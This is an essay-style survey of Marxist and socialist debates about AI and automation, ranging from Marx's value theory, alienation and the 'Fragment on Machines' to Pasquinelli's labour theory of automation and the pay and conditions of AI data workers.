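# Socialist critiques of artificial intelligence under capitalism: automation, alienation and the promise of abolishing labour

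## What do Marxists mean when they call AI a question about the mode of production?

Socialist critics of artificial intelligence ask who owns it, whose work went into it, what it does to the people who work with it, and whether it could end the need to work for a living. They take most of their vocabulary from Karl Marx (1818–1883), the German philosopher and economist, but disagree about nearly everything they have built on it. They disagree most over whether advanced technology can end wage labour by itself or whether a political struggle over ownership has to come first.

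In 2026 these questions reached the mainstream press. On 6 August the German news magazine *Der Spiegel* put Marx on its cover under the headline "Marx sensed it", for a story about AI, the economy and democracy. Fabian Winter's *Marxism, AI and Der Spiegel's fear of revolution* (2026), published on the Trotskyist World Socialist Web Site, is a hostile account of the issue. The story opened with the question of whether the end of capitalism that Marx prophesied was approaching, and the editor-in-chief, Dirk Kurbjuweit, added a commentary titled "Marx or Musk? Neither". Winter complained that the reporters had talked to sacked tech workers and jobless graduates but left out the car plants and warehouses. A few weeks later Minh Schredle, in *Die einfache Antwort*, reported a different complaint from the social scientist Peter Schadt, that newspapers that turn to Marx in a crisis have little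 interest in what he wrote.

AI has changed quickly. By December 2026, the strongest systems can plan and carry out long tasks on a computer, and they often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. People still direct and check much of this work, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, remains a forecast.

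### The machine and its owner

Productive forces are the tools, machines, knowledge and human abilities with which a society produces. They include AI models, the data centres that run them and the skills of the engineers who build them. Relations of production concern who owns and controls the productive forces, and who must work for whom. Together, the forces and relations define a mode of production, which is a type of economy, such as feudalism or capitalism. A Marxist who calls AI a question about the mode of production means that an account of AI must cover these relations as well as the technology.

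Suppose 100 people in an office each process insurance claims for eight hours a day, a total of 800 hours. An AI system then halves the time each claim takes, so 400 hours are enough.

Suppose a firm owns the office and the AI system. Its managers can dismiss 50 of the 100 staff, or keep them all and try to sell twice as much. They have every reason to choose whichever brings more profit, and the staff have no vote.

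Suppose instead that the 100 workers own both, as a cooperative. They can decide to go home after four hours on the same income, but only as long as the office can charge its old prices. If rival firms buy the same system and undercut them, the members must work longer or live on less. *Value Co operatives and Class Justice* (2021) asks more generally whether cooperatives that depend on market exchange end exploitation or reproduce inequality.

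If a state owns AI systems, the hours they save might become a shorter day, quicker payments to claimants or a smaller budget, depending on who controls the state. Marx did not think state sponsorship amounted to workers' control. In a passage that appears in *Korsch on Marx on Gotha on Co-operatives*, he insisted that workers' efforts to establish cooperative production for themselves have "nothing in common with the foundation of co-operative societies with State aid".

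The software is identical in all three offices, though some Marxists would object that owners shape what engineers build, so a cooperative might never have ended up with this system. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx used porridge to make the point about work in general. Its taste "does not tell you who grew the oats", or whether they were slaves, wage workers or free farmers. Similarly, you can't learn from an AI system's test scores who gets the hours it saves.

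Marx also had a theory of how the productive forces and the relations of production change together. In *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), he argued that relations of production at first help the productive forces to grow but later "turn into their fetters", and then "begins an era of social revolution". He added that no social order perishes before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for. A quick reader might conclude that technology drives history. Yet the *Communist Manifesto*, which he wrote with Friedrich Engels in 1848, says that the bourgeoisie, the class of owners, cannot exist without constantly revolutionising its instruments of production, which seems to make the relations of production the driver.

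The philosopher G. A. Cohen's solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Marx* (2003) describes it, is that capitalism exists because it develops the productive forces and would disappear if it stopped doing so. Critics such as Jon Elster replied that Cohen needed to identify a mechanism, since nobody is selecting economies for how well they work. The encyclopedia also calls the historical record "patchy at best" as support for Cohen's view, because stagnant societies have sometimes lasted a very long time.

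### An eight-hour day in two halves

Labour power is the capacity to work, which a wage worker sells for a period of time. Marx included mental as well as physical capabilities in it, so a programmer sells labour power just as a cotton spinner does. The sale has to be for a limited time, because a person who sold their labour power permanently would be a slave. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx called the wage worker free in a double sense, both free to sell this capacity and free of anything else to sell.

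In Marx's theory, the value of a commodity depends on the labour time a society needs to produce it with its normal level of skill and equipment. The value of labour power therefore depends on the time needed to produce what workers require to live and keep working, including food, housing, training and the means to raise children. Marx wrote that this value contains "a historical and moral element", because what people regard as necessities varies between countries and periods.

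Suppose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, that a worker's daily necessities take four hours to produce. In the first four hours of an eight-hour day, which Marx called necessary labour, the worker produces value equal to the wage. The other four hours are surplus labour, and the value the worker adds in them is surplus value, which Marx took to be the source of profit.

With invented prices: let an hour of work add $30 of value. The worker adds $240 in the day and takes home $120. The firm also uses up $60 of equipment and materials, whose value, on Marx's account, passes into the product without growing. Money spent on machines and materials is constant capital (c), money spent on wages is variable capital (v), and with surplus value (s) the product comes to

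c + v + s = 60 + 120 + 120 = $300.

The rate of surplus value is s/v, here 120/120, or 100 per cent.

No one is cheated in this example. The employer paid the full value of the labour power and, like any buyer, may use what was bought, so the employer directs the work and owns what it produces. Marx wrote that the deal was "by no means an injury to the seller", and scholars still argue over whether he thought capitalism unjust. He certainly thought it resembled feudalism more than it appears to. Jacobin's *Karl Marx Was Right* (2022) explains that a lord takes part of the peasant's labour by open force, whereas a wage worker can refuse any contract but goes hungry without one. The worker's unpaid labour is also hard to see, because a wage slip does not separate it from the first four hours.

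### Why firms have to mechanise

An employer who wants more surplus value can lengthen the working day or cut wages, but both meet resistance and have limits. The alternative is to make labour more productive. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx gives the example of a worker who makes 12 articles in a twelve-hour day, until one capitalist finds a way to make 24 in the same time.

| Per worker, per day | Articles | Price each | Sales | Materials and wear | Wage | Surplus value |
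|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms use the old method | 12 | 12d | 12s | 6s | 5s | 1s |
| The first firm with the new method | 24 | 10d | 20s | 12s | 5s | 3s |
| A rival with the old method that matches the new price | 12 | 10d | 10s | 6s | 5s | –1s |
| All firms use the new method | 24 | 9d | 18s | 12s | 5s | 1s |

The third row follows from Marx's numbers, though he did not spell it out, and it shows why owners are compelled to mechanise. The innovator cuts the price to tenpence to sell the larger output and still triples its surplus. A rival that does not mechanise now loses a shilling a day for every worker it employs. So the rivals mechanise too, the price falls to ninepence, and the innovator's advantage disappears. This happens whether or not the owners are greedy or far-sighted.

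Cheaper goods have a lasting effect when they are things that workers buy. Workers' necessities then take less time to produce, so the value of labour power falls. In the eight-hour day, necessary labour might shrink from four hours to three while surplus labour grows from four to five, leaving the length of the day unchanged. Marx wrote that a shorter working day is "by no means what is aimed at" when capitalists save labour. Mechanisation also raises the ratio c/v, which Marx called the organic composition of capital. He derived from this a tendency for the rate of profit to fall.

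James Steinhoff applies this to AI in Socialist Voice's *A Marxist View on AI* (2026). He writes that AI is "first of all, a commodity", which a few large American and Chinese companies and many smaller ones make for sale, and that customers want it because the sellers promise more output from each worker. Like Microsoft's marketing, he equates its usefulness with automating repetitive, low-skill tasks, which is too narrow for systems that prove theorems. But his argument requires only the weaker premise that buyers expect more output for their wage bill, which seems hard to deny.

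### Socialists who reject the value theory

Much of the above depends on the claim that labour time determines value, which many economists, including some Marxists, think is false. Marx himself saw that industries with few workers do not earn lower profits than industries with many, although his theory at first suggests that they should. His attempt to resolve this mismatch ran into technical problems. The economist John Roemer also objected that the mathematics would look the same if one treated corn instead of labour as the commodity that yields more value than it costs.

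Cohen (1979), in *The Labour Theory of Value and the Concept of Exploitation*, argued that socialists do not need the labour theory of value. If the theory is true, a coat's value depends on the labour needed to make such a coat today. A coat that took ten hours to make last year is worth only five hours of labour if coats now take five. The labour actually spent on the coat does not determine its value, so even on the theory's own terms labour does not create value. Workers do create the product that has value. Owners, simply as owners, do not produce it, yet they receive part of its value. Cohen called this the Plain Argument and thought it was what had always motivated socialists.

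An obvious reply is that owners take risks and decide where to invest. Cohen granted that this may help production, but he argued that someone who lends you a knife has not done any of the cutting. He also did not claim that the Plain Argument succeeds, only that any justification for the charge of exploitation would be found in it.

Other Marxists think Cohen conceded too much. The philosopher Nancy Holmstrom, in *Marx and Cohen on Exploitation and the Labor Theory of Value*, argues that Marx's charge of exploitation needs the value theory and that Cohen's substitute is weaker, both morally and theoretically. The Marxist-Humanist Initiative's *Marx Systematically Exploited by Burgis* also sides with Marx against Cohen. The theory still has defenders among economists, including Duncan Foley (2025) in *Defending the Labor Theory of Value*.

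The dispute over Marx's theory of value matters a great deal to whether a company with no workers could make a profit. It has no bearing on who decides what happens to the 400 hours saved in the insurance office, and a socialist who rejects the theory can still accept everything Marx wrote about class and ownership in that case.

### Alienation

Exploitation concerns what workers give up, while alienation concerns what work is like and what it does to people. In *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, Marx distinguished four aspects of alienation: the separation of workers from their product, their activity, their human capacities and one another. He wrote about it in notebooks between April and August 1844, which were first published in 1932 (header to Marx 1932, *Economic & Philosophic Manuscripts of 1844*).

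1. **The product.** Workers make things that belong to someone else. The more they make, the larger the wealth that stands over them and employs them.
2. **The activity.** Workers do not direct their own work and do it only to satisfy needs that lie outside it. The worker, Marx wrote, "feels at home when he is not working".
3. **Human capacities**, or what Marx called species-being. He thought that free, conscious activity is what distinguishes human beings from other animals. Wage labour reduces it to a way of staying alive.
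4. **Other people.** Workers come to see others from the position they themselves occupy at work. And if the product confronts the worker as an alien thing, some other person must own it.

Alienated work need not be miserable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it could be well paid, secure and short. People can also be alienated in Marx's sense without feeling it, because he measured their situation against an account of what a flourishing human life contains. His reliance on that account is the weak spot in his critique, because anyone who believes that human beings are solitary and selfish by nature can accept his description of the workplace and see nothing wrong with it.

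Marx blamed alienation on capitalist social relations rather than machinery, which he expected to help end it. Many readers doubt this, because a communist society would presumably need large-scale industry too, and it isn't obvious why a production line would feel different under common ownership. Marx barely answered this objection, and most replies come from later commentators.

### The two phases of communist society

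Marx disliked drawing up plans for the future, and his fullest sketch of one is in *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, a set of notes on a German party programme. He wrote the notes in 1875, but they appeared publicly only in 1890–91, in abridged form.

In the first phase of communism, society owns the means of production in common, and individuals can own only articles of consumption. Marx described a system of certificates for this phase in *Critique of the Gotha Programme*. A worker who works eight hours might contribute two of them to common funds, which replace and expand equipment, insure against disasters, and pay for administration, schools, health services and people who cannot work. The worker then receives a certificate for six hours, which can be exchanged for goods that took six hours to make. The two deducted hours resemble surplus labour, but no private owner collects them,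 and they benefit the worker as a member of society.

Marx acknowledged that this would still be unfair in some ways. A stronger worker earns more than a weaker one, and two people with equal certificates live very differently if one of them has three children to feed. He thought such defects were unavoidable in a society that has only just emerged from capitalism.

In the higher phase, distribution is based on need: "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs!" Marx called both phases communist. Later Marxists often contrast the two words, using "socialism" for the first phase, with common ownership and reward according to work done, and "communism" for the second.

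Marx attached conditions to the second phase of communism. People must no longer be subordinate to a division of labour that splits mental from physical work. Labour must have become "life's prime want", something people would choose to do. The productive forces must have grown, along with the abilities of the people who use them, until wealth is abundant. Better machines contribute most plainly to the last condition, and Marx placed all of these conditions after the change in ownership.

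## Did Marx think that machines would abolish labour?

Marx expected machines to make necessary work much shorter, but only once workers had taken control of production. He and Engels also wrote that communism "does away with labour", and readers still argue about how the two claims fit together.

The abolition of labour can mean the end of work that people do under compulsion for a wage, or the end of all necessary work. A farming commune without bosses or wages has abolished wage labour, but its members still have to milk the cows. If machines did all the milking, cooking and nursing, and a few families owned the machines, necessary work would be over, but everyone else would depend on those families for food.

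### Labour and self-activity

In *The German Ideology*, written in 1845–46, Marx and Engels compared wage workers with serfs who had run away to the towns. The serfs wanted to carry on their trades without a lord, and so "only arrived at free labour". Marx and Engels thought wage workers could not escape in the same way, because labour itself is the condition that society forces on them. They argued that earlier revolutions had only handed labour to different people, whereas a communist revolution "does away with labour" and with classes.

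In the same text, Marx and Engels wrote of "the transformation of labour into self-activity", meaning activity in which people develop their own capacities while they produce what they live on. People would still do necessary work, but no longer in a form that "only sustains their life by stunting it". By labour they meant more than wage labour, because they described it as the condition of every society up to their own, including those based on slavery and serfdom.

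Marx and Engels thought that only large-scale industry, with its machines, made it possible to abolish private property, and that workers would then have to take over the productive forces in a revolution.

### The "Fragment on Machines"

Marx gave machines a larger role in some twenty pages that he drafted in 1857–58 and never published. They are part of the *Grundrisse* ("outlines"), a set of notebooks first published in Moscow in 1939–41. Readers have called these pages the "Fragment on Machines" since the early 1960s, according to *General Intellect*, an essay on the philosophy site Krisis. The argument of *The Fragment on Machines* has five steps.

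1. **Skill moves into the machine.** A craftsman's tool depends on the hand that guides it. Employers split the craft into simpler and simpler motions until a mechanism can perform them. The worker then becomes a "watchman and regulator" who stands beside the process and guards against stoppages.
2. **Output depends less on hours worked.** It depends more on the state of science and technology, so that the quantity of goods is out of all proportion to the labour time that goes into them.
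3. **Owners still reckon wealth in labour time.** Their profit comes from surplus labour, so they reduce the time that each article takes and use the time saved to get more surplus labour. For this reason Marx called capital "the moving contradiction".
4. **The measure fails.** Once direct labour is no longer the main source of wealth, labour time can no longer measure it, and "production based on exchange value breaks down".
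5. **Free time becomes the measure instead.** Marx quoted an anonymous pamphlet of 1821, whose author thought a nation truly wealthy when its people worked six hours a day rather than twelve.

Marx used the term "general intellect" only once, in English, to mean a society's shared knowledge that has become a force of production in modern industry. He described locomotives, telegraphs and spinning machines as "organs of the human brain, created by the human hand". Matteo Pasquinelli's *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* connects the term with the March of Intellect, a British campaign for popular education that *The London Magazine* endorsed in 1828 for the good of the "general intellect of the country". Socialists who regard AI as a store of collective knowledge have made the term famous again.

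Marx thought that machines would not bring capitalism down without action by workers. He wrote that "the mass of workers must themselves appropriate their own surplus labour", and he thought free time would grow for everyone only if they did. Until then, he thought, the most advanced machinery forces people to work longer than they did with the crudest tools.

Necessary work does not vanish in the Fragment either. Society reduces it to a minimum, but "labour cannot become play", contrary to the hopes of the French utopian socialist Charles Fourier. Marx expected free time to change people, who would then return to production with more knowledge and wider abilities.

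### Did Marx drop the argument?

Uchida (1988), in *Marx's Grundrisse and Hegel's Logic*, takes the prediction of a breakdown literally. On this reading, as almost the whole product needs less and less labour, the law of value loses its basis and capitalism ceases to exist. The German political scientist Michael Heinrich thinks Marx made a mistake here and later corrected it. Heinrich (2013), in *The 'Fragment on Machines'*, breaks the prediction into four deductions and finds a fault in each.

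The first deduction is that direct labour will keep disappearing from production. Heinrich replies that owners install a machine only if it costs less than the wages it saves. Suppose a machine costs $250,000 and makes 10,000 articles before it wears out, which adds $25 to the cost of each. If it saves one hour of work per article and the wage is $20 an hour, the owner would lose $5 an article by using it and will keep the workers.

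Marx next inferred that direct labour would stop being the great source of wealth. Heinrich objects that if wealth means useful things, direct labour never was, because nature and tools always contributed as well. If wealth means value, the labour that went into building the machine counts too. Marx had not yet separated concrete labour, such as weaving or carpentry, from abstract labour, which is labour considered simply as a share of society's total effort. He first did so clearly in 1859, and in his mature theory only abstract labour forms value.

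The same distinction refutes the claim that labour time will cease to be the measure of value. In Marx's theory, value was never measured by the hours one person spends at one bench, so a fall in those hours does not affect the theory. Heinrich points out that Marx never explained why difficulty in measuring value should cause capitalism to collapse.

Heinrich also has an explanation for the lapse. Marx had waited years for an economic crisis that would set off a revolution, and when one began in 1857, he feared he would finish his book too late. The crisis soon passed, and capitalist production came out of it stronger. By the time of *Capital*, Marx had reduced the great contradiction to a riddle from the eighteenth-century economist François Quesnay, who had asked why capitalists keep making their products cheaper if they care only about exchange value. Marx's answer, according to Heinrich,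 is that capitalists want surplus value, which increases when the goods that workers buy become cheaper.

Spence (2019), in *Marx against Marx*, is also critical of the Fragment, and considers it out of step with the rest of Marx's thought. In Spence's view, the Fragment's real theme is fixed capital (long-lasting equipment), not the general intellect. Marques (2022), in *Intelecto geral*, treats the general intellect as a misconception that Marx overcame.

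Heinrich's objection to the predicted collapse is hard to answer, and it does not depend on the labour theory of value. His point about the cost of machines is weaker than it looks, because the limit moves whenever machines become cheaper. Marx kept the idea that free time is the real measure of wealth, and nothing Heinrich says counts against it.

The Fragment owes much of its fame to Italian autonomists, Marxists who see workers' struggles as the force that drives capitalism to change. In *Marx Beyond Marx* (1979), the philosopher Antonio Negri treated the *Grundrisse* as the high point of Marx's thought. He took the Fragment to show that the law of value was breaking down, and that employers increasingly had to rely on political command to keep people working. Negri thought people should read the *Grundrisse* "for itself", not as a draft of *Capital*. Heinrich thinks this means accepting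 its results uncritically.

Paolo Virno's version is more careful. In *A Grammar of the Multitude* (2001), he argued that the general intellect exists in people's ability to speak, learn and cooperate as well as in machinery. He also thought that what Marx foresaw had largely happened by the late twentieth century, but without any liberation. Knowledge had become the leading force of production, he argued, while employers still paid and disciplined people by the hour. This version fits the fact that capitalism has survived, but it makes the Fragment a description of modern industry rather than a reason to expect the end of capitalism.

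### Machines and hours in *Capital*

In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Marx asked why machines had lengthened the working day. Part of his answer was that owners gain by running a machine for more hours each day. A machine that runs 16 hours a day for seven and a half years adds no more value to its products than one that runs eight hours a day for 15 years, but its owner collects the surplus in half the time, with less risk that a better model will make the machine obsolete first.

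An owner who replaces most of the workers with machines has a strong motive to make the rest work longer. If 24 workers each give one hour of surplus labour in a twelve-hour day, the owner gets 24 hours in total. Two workers could provide as much in the same day only if they worked all twelve hours for the owner and none for their own wages.

Marx knew that working hours could also fall. Working-class revolt had forced Parliament to limit them. When Robert Gardner cut the day from twelve hours to eleven at his two Preston factories in 1844, he got the same output at the same cost. But employers responded to shorter hours by speeding up the machines. Marx cited Lord Ashley, who told the House of Commons in 1844 that a worker following a pair of spinning mules walked eight miles in a twelve-hour day in 1815 and twenty miles in 1832.

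Aristotle dreamed that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would need no slaves. Marx remarked sarcastically that the ancients had failed to grasp that machinery is "the surest means of lengthening the working-day". He thought that machinery by itself shortens labour, and he blamed its capitalist use for the longer working day.

Marx did not expect the working day to disappear after capitalism, because he thought workers would want a higher standard of living and would still have to build up reserves and new equipment. Their hours could fall as productivity rose and as everyone able to work took a share. Suppose that 75 out of 100 able-bodied people work eight hours a day. If the other 25 join in, the same 600 hours come to six each. Marx wrote that sharing out the work can shorten the day no further once everyone works.

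The best-known passage on the subject is in the third volume of *Capital*, which Marx drafted in the mid-1860s and Engels published after Marx's death. It divides life into a realm of necessity, the work needed to meet people's wants, and a realm of freedom. Marx wrote that the realm of necessity remains "under all possible modes of production". People can be free within it only in a limited sense, by managing the work together and doing it with as little effort as possible, in conditions worthy of human beings. He thought true freedom begins beyond it, in activity that people pursue for its own sake, and he called a shorter working day the "basic prerequisite" for that freedom.

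Marx also explained why a shorter day need not make a society poorer. Nine hours of necessary labour and three of surplus make a twelve-hour day. If productivity triples, the necessary labour takes three hours, and the day can fall to six hours with the same three hours of surplus, each of which produces more. Marx had a practical demand in mind as well as a distant future. EconoSpeak (2024) connects this passage with the six-hour day of the Fragment and with a resolution on limiting working hours that he drafted for the International Working Men's Association.

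In the third volume of *Capital*, Marx treats labour as something people want to finish as early as possible, which is difficult to reconcile with his expectation in the *Critique of the Gotha Programme* that labour would become "life's prime want".

### Abolished, shortened or transformed?

On one reading, Marx wanted to abolish only wage labour. This fits the later texts well, since he said repeatedly that necessary work would continue. This reading is slightly too narrow for *The German Ideology*, where the target is all labour that one class can force on another.

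Other readers think Marx promised the end of all necessary work. They can cite the phrase "does away with labour" and the vanishing worker in the Fragment, but he directly contradicted this reading in the third volume of *Capital* and in the Fragment itself, a few pages after the prediction of breakdown.

The dates fit poorly with the idea that Marx moved from wanting to abolish labour in his youth to merely wanting less of it later. He was already describing fulfilling work in 1844, before *The German Ideology*, and he called labour a prime want in 1875, a decade after drafting the passage on the realm of freedom. He seems to have gone back and forth between making work better and making it shorter. A society could do both, but he never explained how much it should rely on each.

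The philosopher Hannah Arendt thought the difficulty went deeper. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she distinguished labour, the endless toil that keeps bodies alive, from work, which produces lasting things such as tables and buildings. She argued that Marx defined human beings by their labour but envisaged a society that no longer needed it. In an article on her interpretation of Marx, W. A. Suchting notes that she found many of Marx's analyses profound but called this contradiction "fundamental and flagrant".

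Marx's defenders reply that he used "labour" for both of the activities she separated, building a house as well as scrubbing its floors, so he could consistently want more making and less toil. They add that, judging by the third volume of *Capital*, he did not envisage a society without necessary labour. These replies resolve most of the contradiction, but not the tension between the third volume and the Gotha notes.

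They do not address another of Arendt's criticisms. For Work / Against Work reproduces a passage in which she wrote that Marx's hope for free time rested on the illusion that labour power, like energy, can never be lost, so whatever people do not use up in toil must go into something else. She expected them to spend their spare time consuming. Marx assumed that they would spend it on art, science and their own development, but he offered very little evidence.

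### Abundance, or work that people want to do

If some necessary work remains under communism, people have to do it without wages and, on most readings, without force. G. A. Cohen asked what could make this possible. He rejected the idea that society would legally oblige everyone to contribute, because Marx wanted people to develop freely. He concluded that Marx relied on a "technological fix" in which production would become so abundant that all could work as they pleased and take what they liked without depriving anyone. Cohen thought such abundance was ecologically impossible, though Marx could perhaps be excused for expecting it in the nineteenth century. He urged socialists to hope instead that people would serve one another from a sense of equality.

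In *What Makes Communism Possible?*, Kandiyali denies that Marx needed limitless abundance. Marx wrote that wealth would flow "more abundantly", which means more than in 1875, not without limit. Cohen admitted that his interpretation came partly from childhood memories of how communists answered objections. Even if goods were abundant, much work would remain, because children, the old and the sick would still need care, and women have done most of that work.

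Kandiyali starts from notes that Marx wrote in 1844 on the economist James Mill. On this account, someone who produces in an unalienated way enjoys the activity, enjoys meeting another person's need, and knows that the other person appreciates it. Kandiyali gives the example of a carpenter who takes pleasure in making tables, then learns that they were used as firewood because of a shipping mix-up. The work now seems pointless, even though it took real skill. If people want to be useful in this way, they have a reason to provide what others need, and a fairly high level of technology is enough for them to do so.

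The work people enjoy may not be the work that others need. Kandiyali replies that people would choose with those needs in mind, so that a would-be architect in a town full of architects might train as a doctor. Everyone could share the drudgery. It is harder to know what millions of strangers need. He points out that much health care, education and family care already happens outside markets, but accepts that communism might have to keep markets as a source of information.

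The two interpretations also imply different attitudes to AI. Cohen compared Marx's communism to a jazz band in which each player seeks only their own fulfilment and needs the others to achieve it. If AI could replace the rest of the band, Marx would have no reason for regret on Cohen's interpretation, but he would on Kandiyali's, because part of a musician's fulfilment is helping the others to play.

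Kandiyali's reading of Marx is the stronger one, since Marx said outright that necessary work exists in every form of society. But a theory of human fulfilment cannot settle whether enough people would volunteer for night shifts in a care home.

### Lafargue and Marcuse

Some of Marx's heirs had little patience with the idea of labour as a prime want. His son-in-law, the French socialist Paul Lafargue, published *The Right to Be Lazy* in 1880. He mocked the workers of the 1848 revolution for demanding a right to work and proposed a legal maximum of three hours a day. He argued that employers put off buying machines because workers toil long hours for little pay, and that workers could force them to mechanise by refusing such work, instead of waiting for machines to shorten the day. He sincerely embraced the dream of Aristotle's that Marx had cited sarcastically, and called the machine the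 redeemer of humanity. Even so, his three-hour day would shorten necessary work without ending it.

Herbert Marcuse, a German-American philosopher of the Frankfurt School, argued in *Eros and Civilization* (1955) that modern societies impose far more discipline on people than civilisation requires, and that automation could reduce necessary labour to a minimum. In "The End of Utopia", a 1967 lecture in West Berlin, he said that Marx had been too cautious in placing freedom beyond work. Marcuse wanted freedom within necessary work too, and agreed with Fourier that work could become play. People would still do the same tasks, but the tasks would no longer be distinct from play. This is easier to imagine for creative work, such as designing a bridge, than for unpleasant work, such as cleaning a sewer.

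The post-work programmes of the 2010s revived much of this hope. Marcuse did not expect machines alone to fulfil it. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), where he quoted the Fragment on automation, he argued that workers in rich countries had come to want the goods that kept them at work, and so had lost much of their reason to demand anything else.

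## Is AI built out of workers' knowledge?

Matteo Pasquinelli, a philosopher of science at Ca' Foscari University in Venice, uses the term "labour theory of automation" for an idea from Marx's "Fragment on Machines". According to this theory, people first divide a job into simple tasks, and the machine then copies the division. Pasquinelli thinks AI came about in the same way, which would make it partly the creation of the people whose work it automates.

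### Logarithms made like pins

The classic example is the engineer Gaspard de Prony's project, begun in 1791, to compute tables of some 200,000 logarithms as a monument to France's new metric system. The historian Lorraine Daston (2017) recounts in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* that de Prony had read Adam Smith's description of a pin factory, where each worker performs one small operation, and decided to "manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins".

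The English mathematician Charles Babbage described de Prony's staff in a letter to the chemist Humphry Davy in 1822. Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight skilled calculators turned the formulas into numbers and checked the results. Sixty to eighty others, few of whom knew more than basic arithmetic, did the additions and subtractions.

Addition and subtraction were enough because of a technique called the method of differences. Babbage tested a small model of his calculating engine with the formula x² + x + 41. For x = 0 to 4, the formula gives 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61. The gaps are 2, 4, 6 and 8, each 2 larger than the one before, so the next gap is 10 and the next value is 71. This gives the answer without squaring anything. Logarithms do not follow such a simple formula, but one of this kind approximates them very closely over a short stretch, so the skilled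 calculators supplied new starting numbers every 200 entries.

Babbage saw that a machine could do the additions. He told Davy that with his Difference Engine, 12 people could do the work of 96. De Prony had noticed that his least intelligent workers made the fewest mistakes, and Babbage took this as a sign that the work required no thought.

Babbage, in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832), also explained why dividing a job saves money even without a machine. An employer can buy only the skill each task requires. This is now known as the Babbage principle. In his example, a man skilled in tempering needles earned eight to ten shillings a day, while turning a wheel cost sixpence a day. If a man on eight shillings spent half his day at the wheel, his employer would pay four shillings for work worth threepence. The American Marxist Harry Braverman, who gave the principle its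 name in 1974, made it central to his account of how managers strip jobs of skill.

Daston's history supports the Babbage principle better than it supports the labour theory of automation. De Prony's tables never appeared in full, and the Difference Engine was only ever used to entertain guests at parties. When Britain's Nautical Almanac, an annual set of tables for navigators, introduced calculating machines around 1930, the machines did not fit the existing division of labour. One man used to spend four or five months on the Moon's transits, but with machines the job took six or seven people and at least 100 sets of instructions. The machines also rarely calculated as people do. Even so, the new methods cost at least 20 per cent less, partly because lower-paid young women replaced well-paid human calculators, many of whom had worked at home. Managers did organise the work before they mechanised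 it, but they redesigned it to suit the machines.

Pasquinelli also attributes to Adam Smith the theory that machines copy the organisation of tasks. *A Nitpicky post on Matteo Pasquinelli's The Eye of the Master* disputes this, and the idea seems to come from Babbage. Smith argued that someone who does one simple operation all day is likely to think of an easier way to do it. He told the story of a boy who opened and shut a valve on an early steam engine, until he tied a string from the valve to another part of the engine and went off to play. Smith's account arguably suits socialists better, because in it the workers are the inventors.

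### From the loom to the language model

Pasquinelli applied the theory to AI in *The Eye of the Master* (2023). A loom embodies a single division of labour, but one machine-learning model can imitate many kinds of work, such as translating a letter and describing a photograph, because it adjusts its internal numbers by trial and error until they fit the patterns in its training data. Pasquinelli calls this "the automation of automation", because engineers no longer have to design a new machine for each task. A reviewer complained that the book neglected the voices of people impoverished by technology. Pasquinelli replied in *Beyond the Schism of Value Form and Labor Form in AI Studies* (2024) that he had used the theory to recognise the intellectual contribution of the lower classes.

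Pasquinelli (2025), in *Vectors for Workers*, the Deutscher Memorial Prize lecture that he gave in London that November, divided theories of automation into four kinds:

- Standpoint theories start from social conflict. Employers may install machines to defeat strikes, for example.
- Labour theories start from the division of labour, as Babbage did.
- Metric theories start from measurement. Factories used clocks to measure work before inventors built machines on the same principle.
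- Value theories start from profit. Owners select the machines that increase it, whatever their design.

Pasquinelli wants to combine all four, and he proposes the token as a unit for measuring automated work. Tokens are the pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. Pasquinelli treats tokens as units of "microtasks", so workers who pay for an AI service are buying tokens to automate part of their own jobs.

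This is a useful description of the bill, but a token is a poor measure of work, because a thousand tokens of small talk cost the same as a thousand tokens of legal advice from the same model. The Babbage principle is a better parallel, since a firm that sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model pays only for the skill each task requires.

Language models fit the labour theory of automation less well than the Difference Engine does, because nobody had to break writing down into simple steps before a machine could learn to write. Pasquinelli answers that "all knowledge is a division of labour at large", but if every body of knowledge counts as a division of labour, no machine could ever be evidence against the theory. As Daston warns, turning calculation into step-by-step procedures is far from doing the same for intelligence. The more modest claim that language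 models learn from the recorded work of millions of people still holds.

### The people who label, rate and write

Data workers contribute directly to AI models by labelling images, rating answers, screening out violent or sexual material and writing examples for models to imitate. AI companies often hire them through contractors and online platforms.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America, is based on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent said they were paid when no tasks were available. About half believed they were training AI to replace other workers, and 36 per cent believed they were training it to replace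 themselves. The union organises these workers and ran the survey with the advocacy group TechEquity, and such a small sample may not be representative.

Pay has been far lower in Kenya. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers at the contractor Sama in Nairobi took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling abusive text for OpenAI. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) found Kenyans still doing underpaid work on AI training, content moderation and sex chatbots.

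AI companies have started to pay for professional expertise. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that a computer can test whether code runs but has no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. So AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed criteria for good work. One supplier, Mercor, says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

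Some of this work pays very well. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites recruiters' advertisements offering lawyers that rate. But AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists median advertised rates in law, medicine and finance for November and early December 2026 that range from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. Advertised rates are also a poor guide to yearly earnings, because the work can stop at any time.

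Katya, one of the workers in the 凤凰网 article, had gone into content marketing and found that AI had already automated much of the field. She took a job through Mercor writing questions, ideal answers and criteria for a client whose name she never learned, and had to install monitoring software on her computer. Two days after she started, the project was paused, and within days a supervisor announced that it had been cancelled. Like most of the workers in the article, she used a false name because she feared retaliation.

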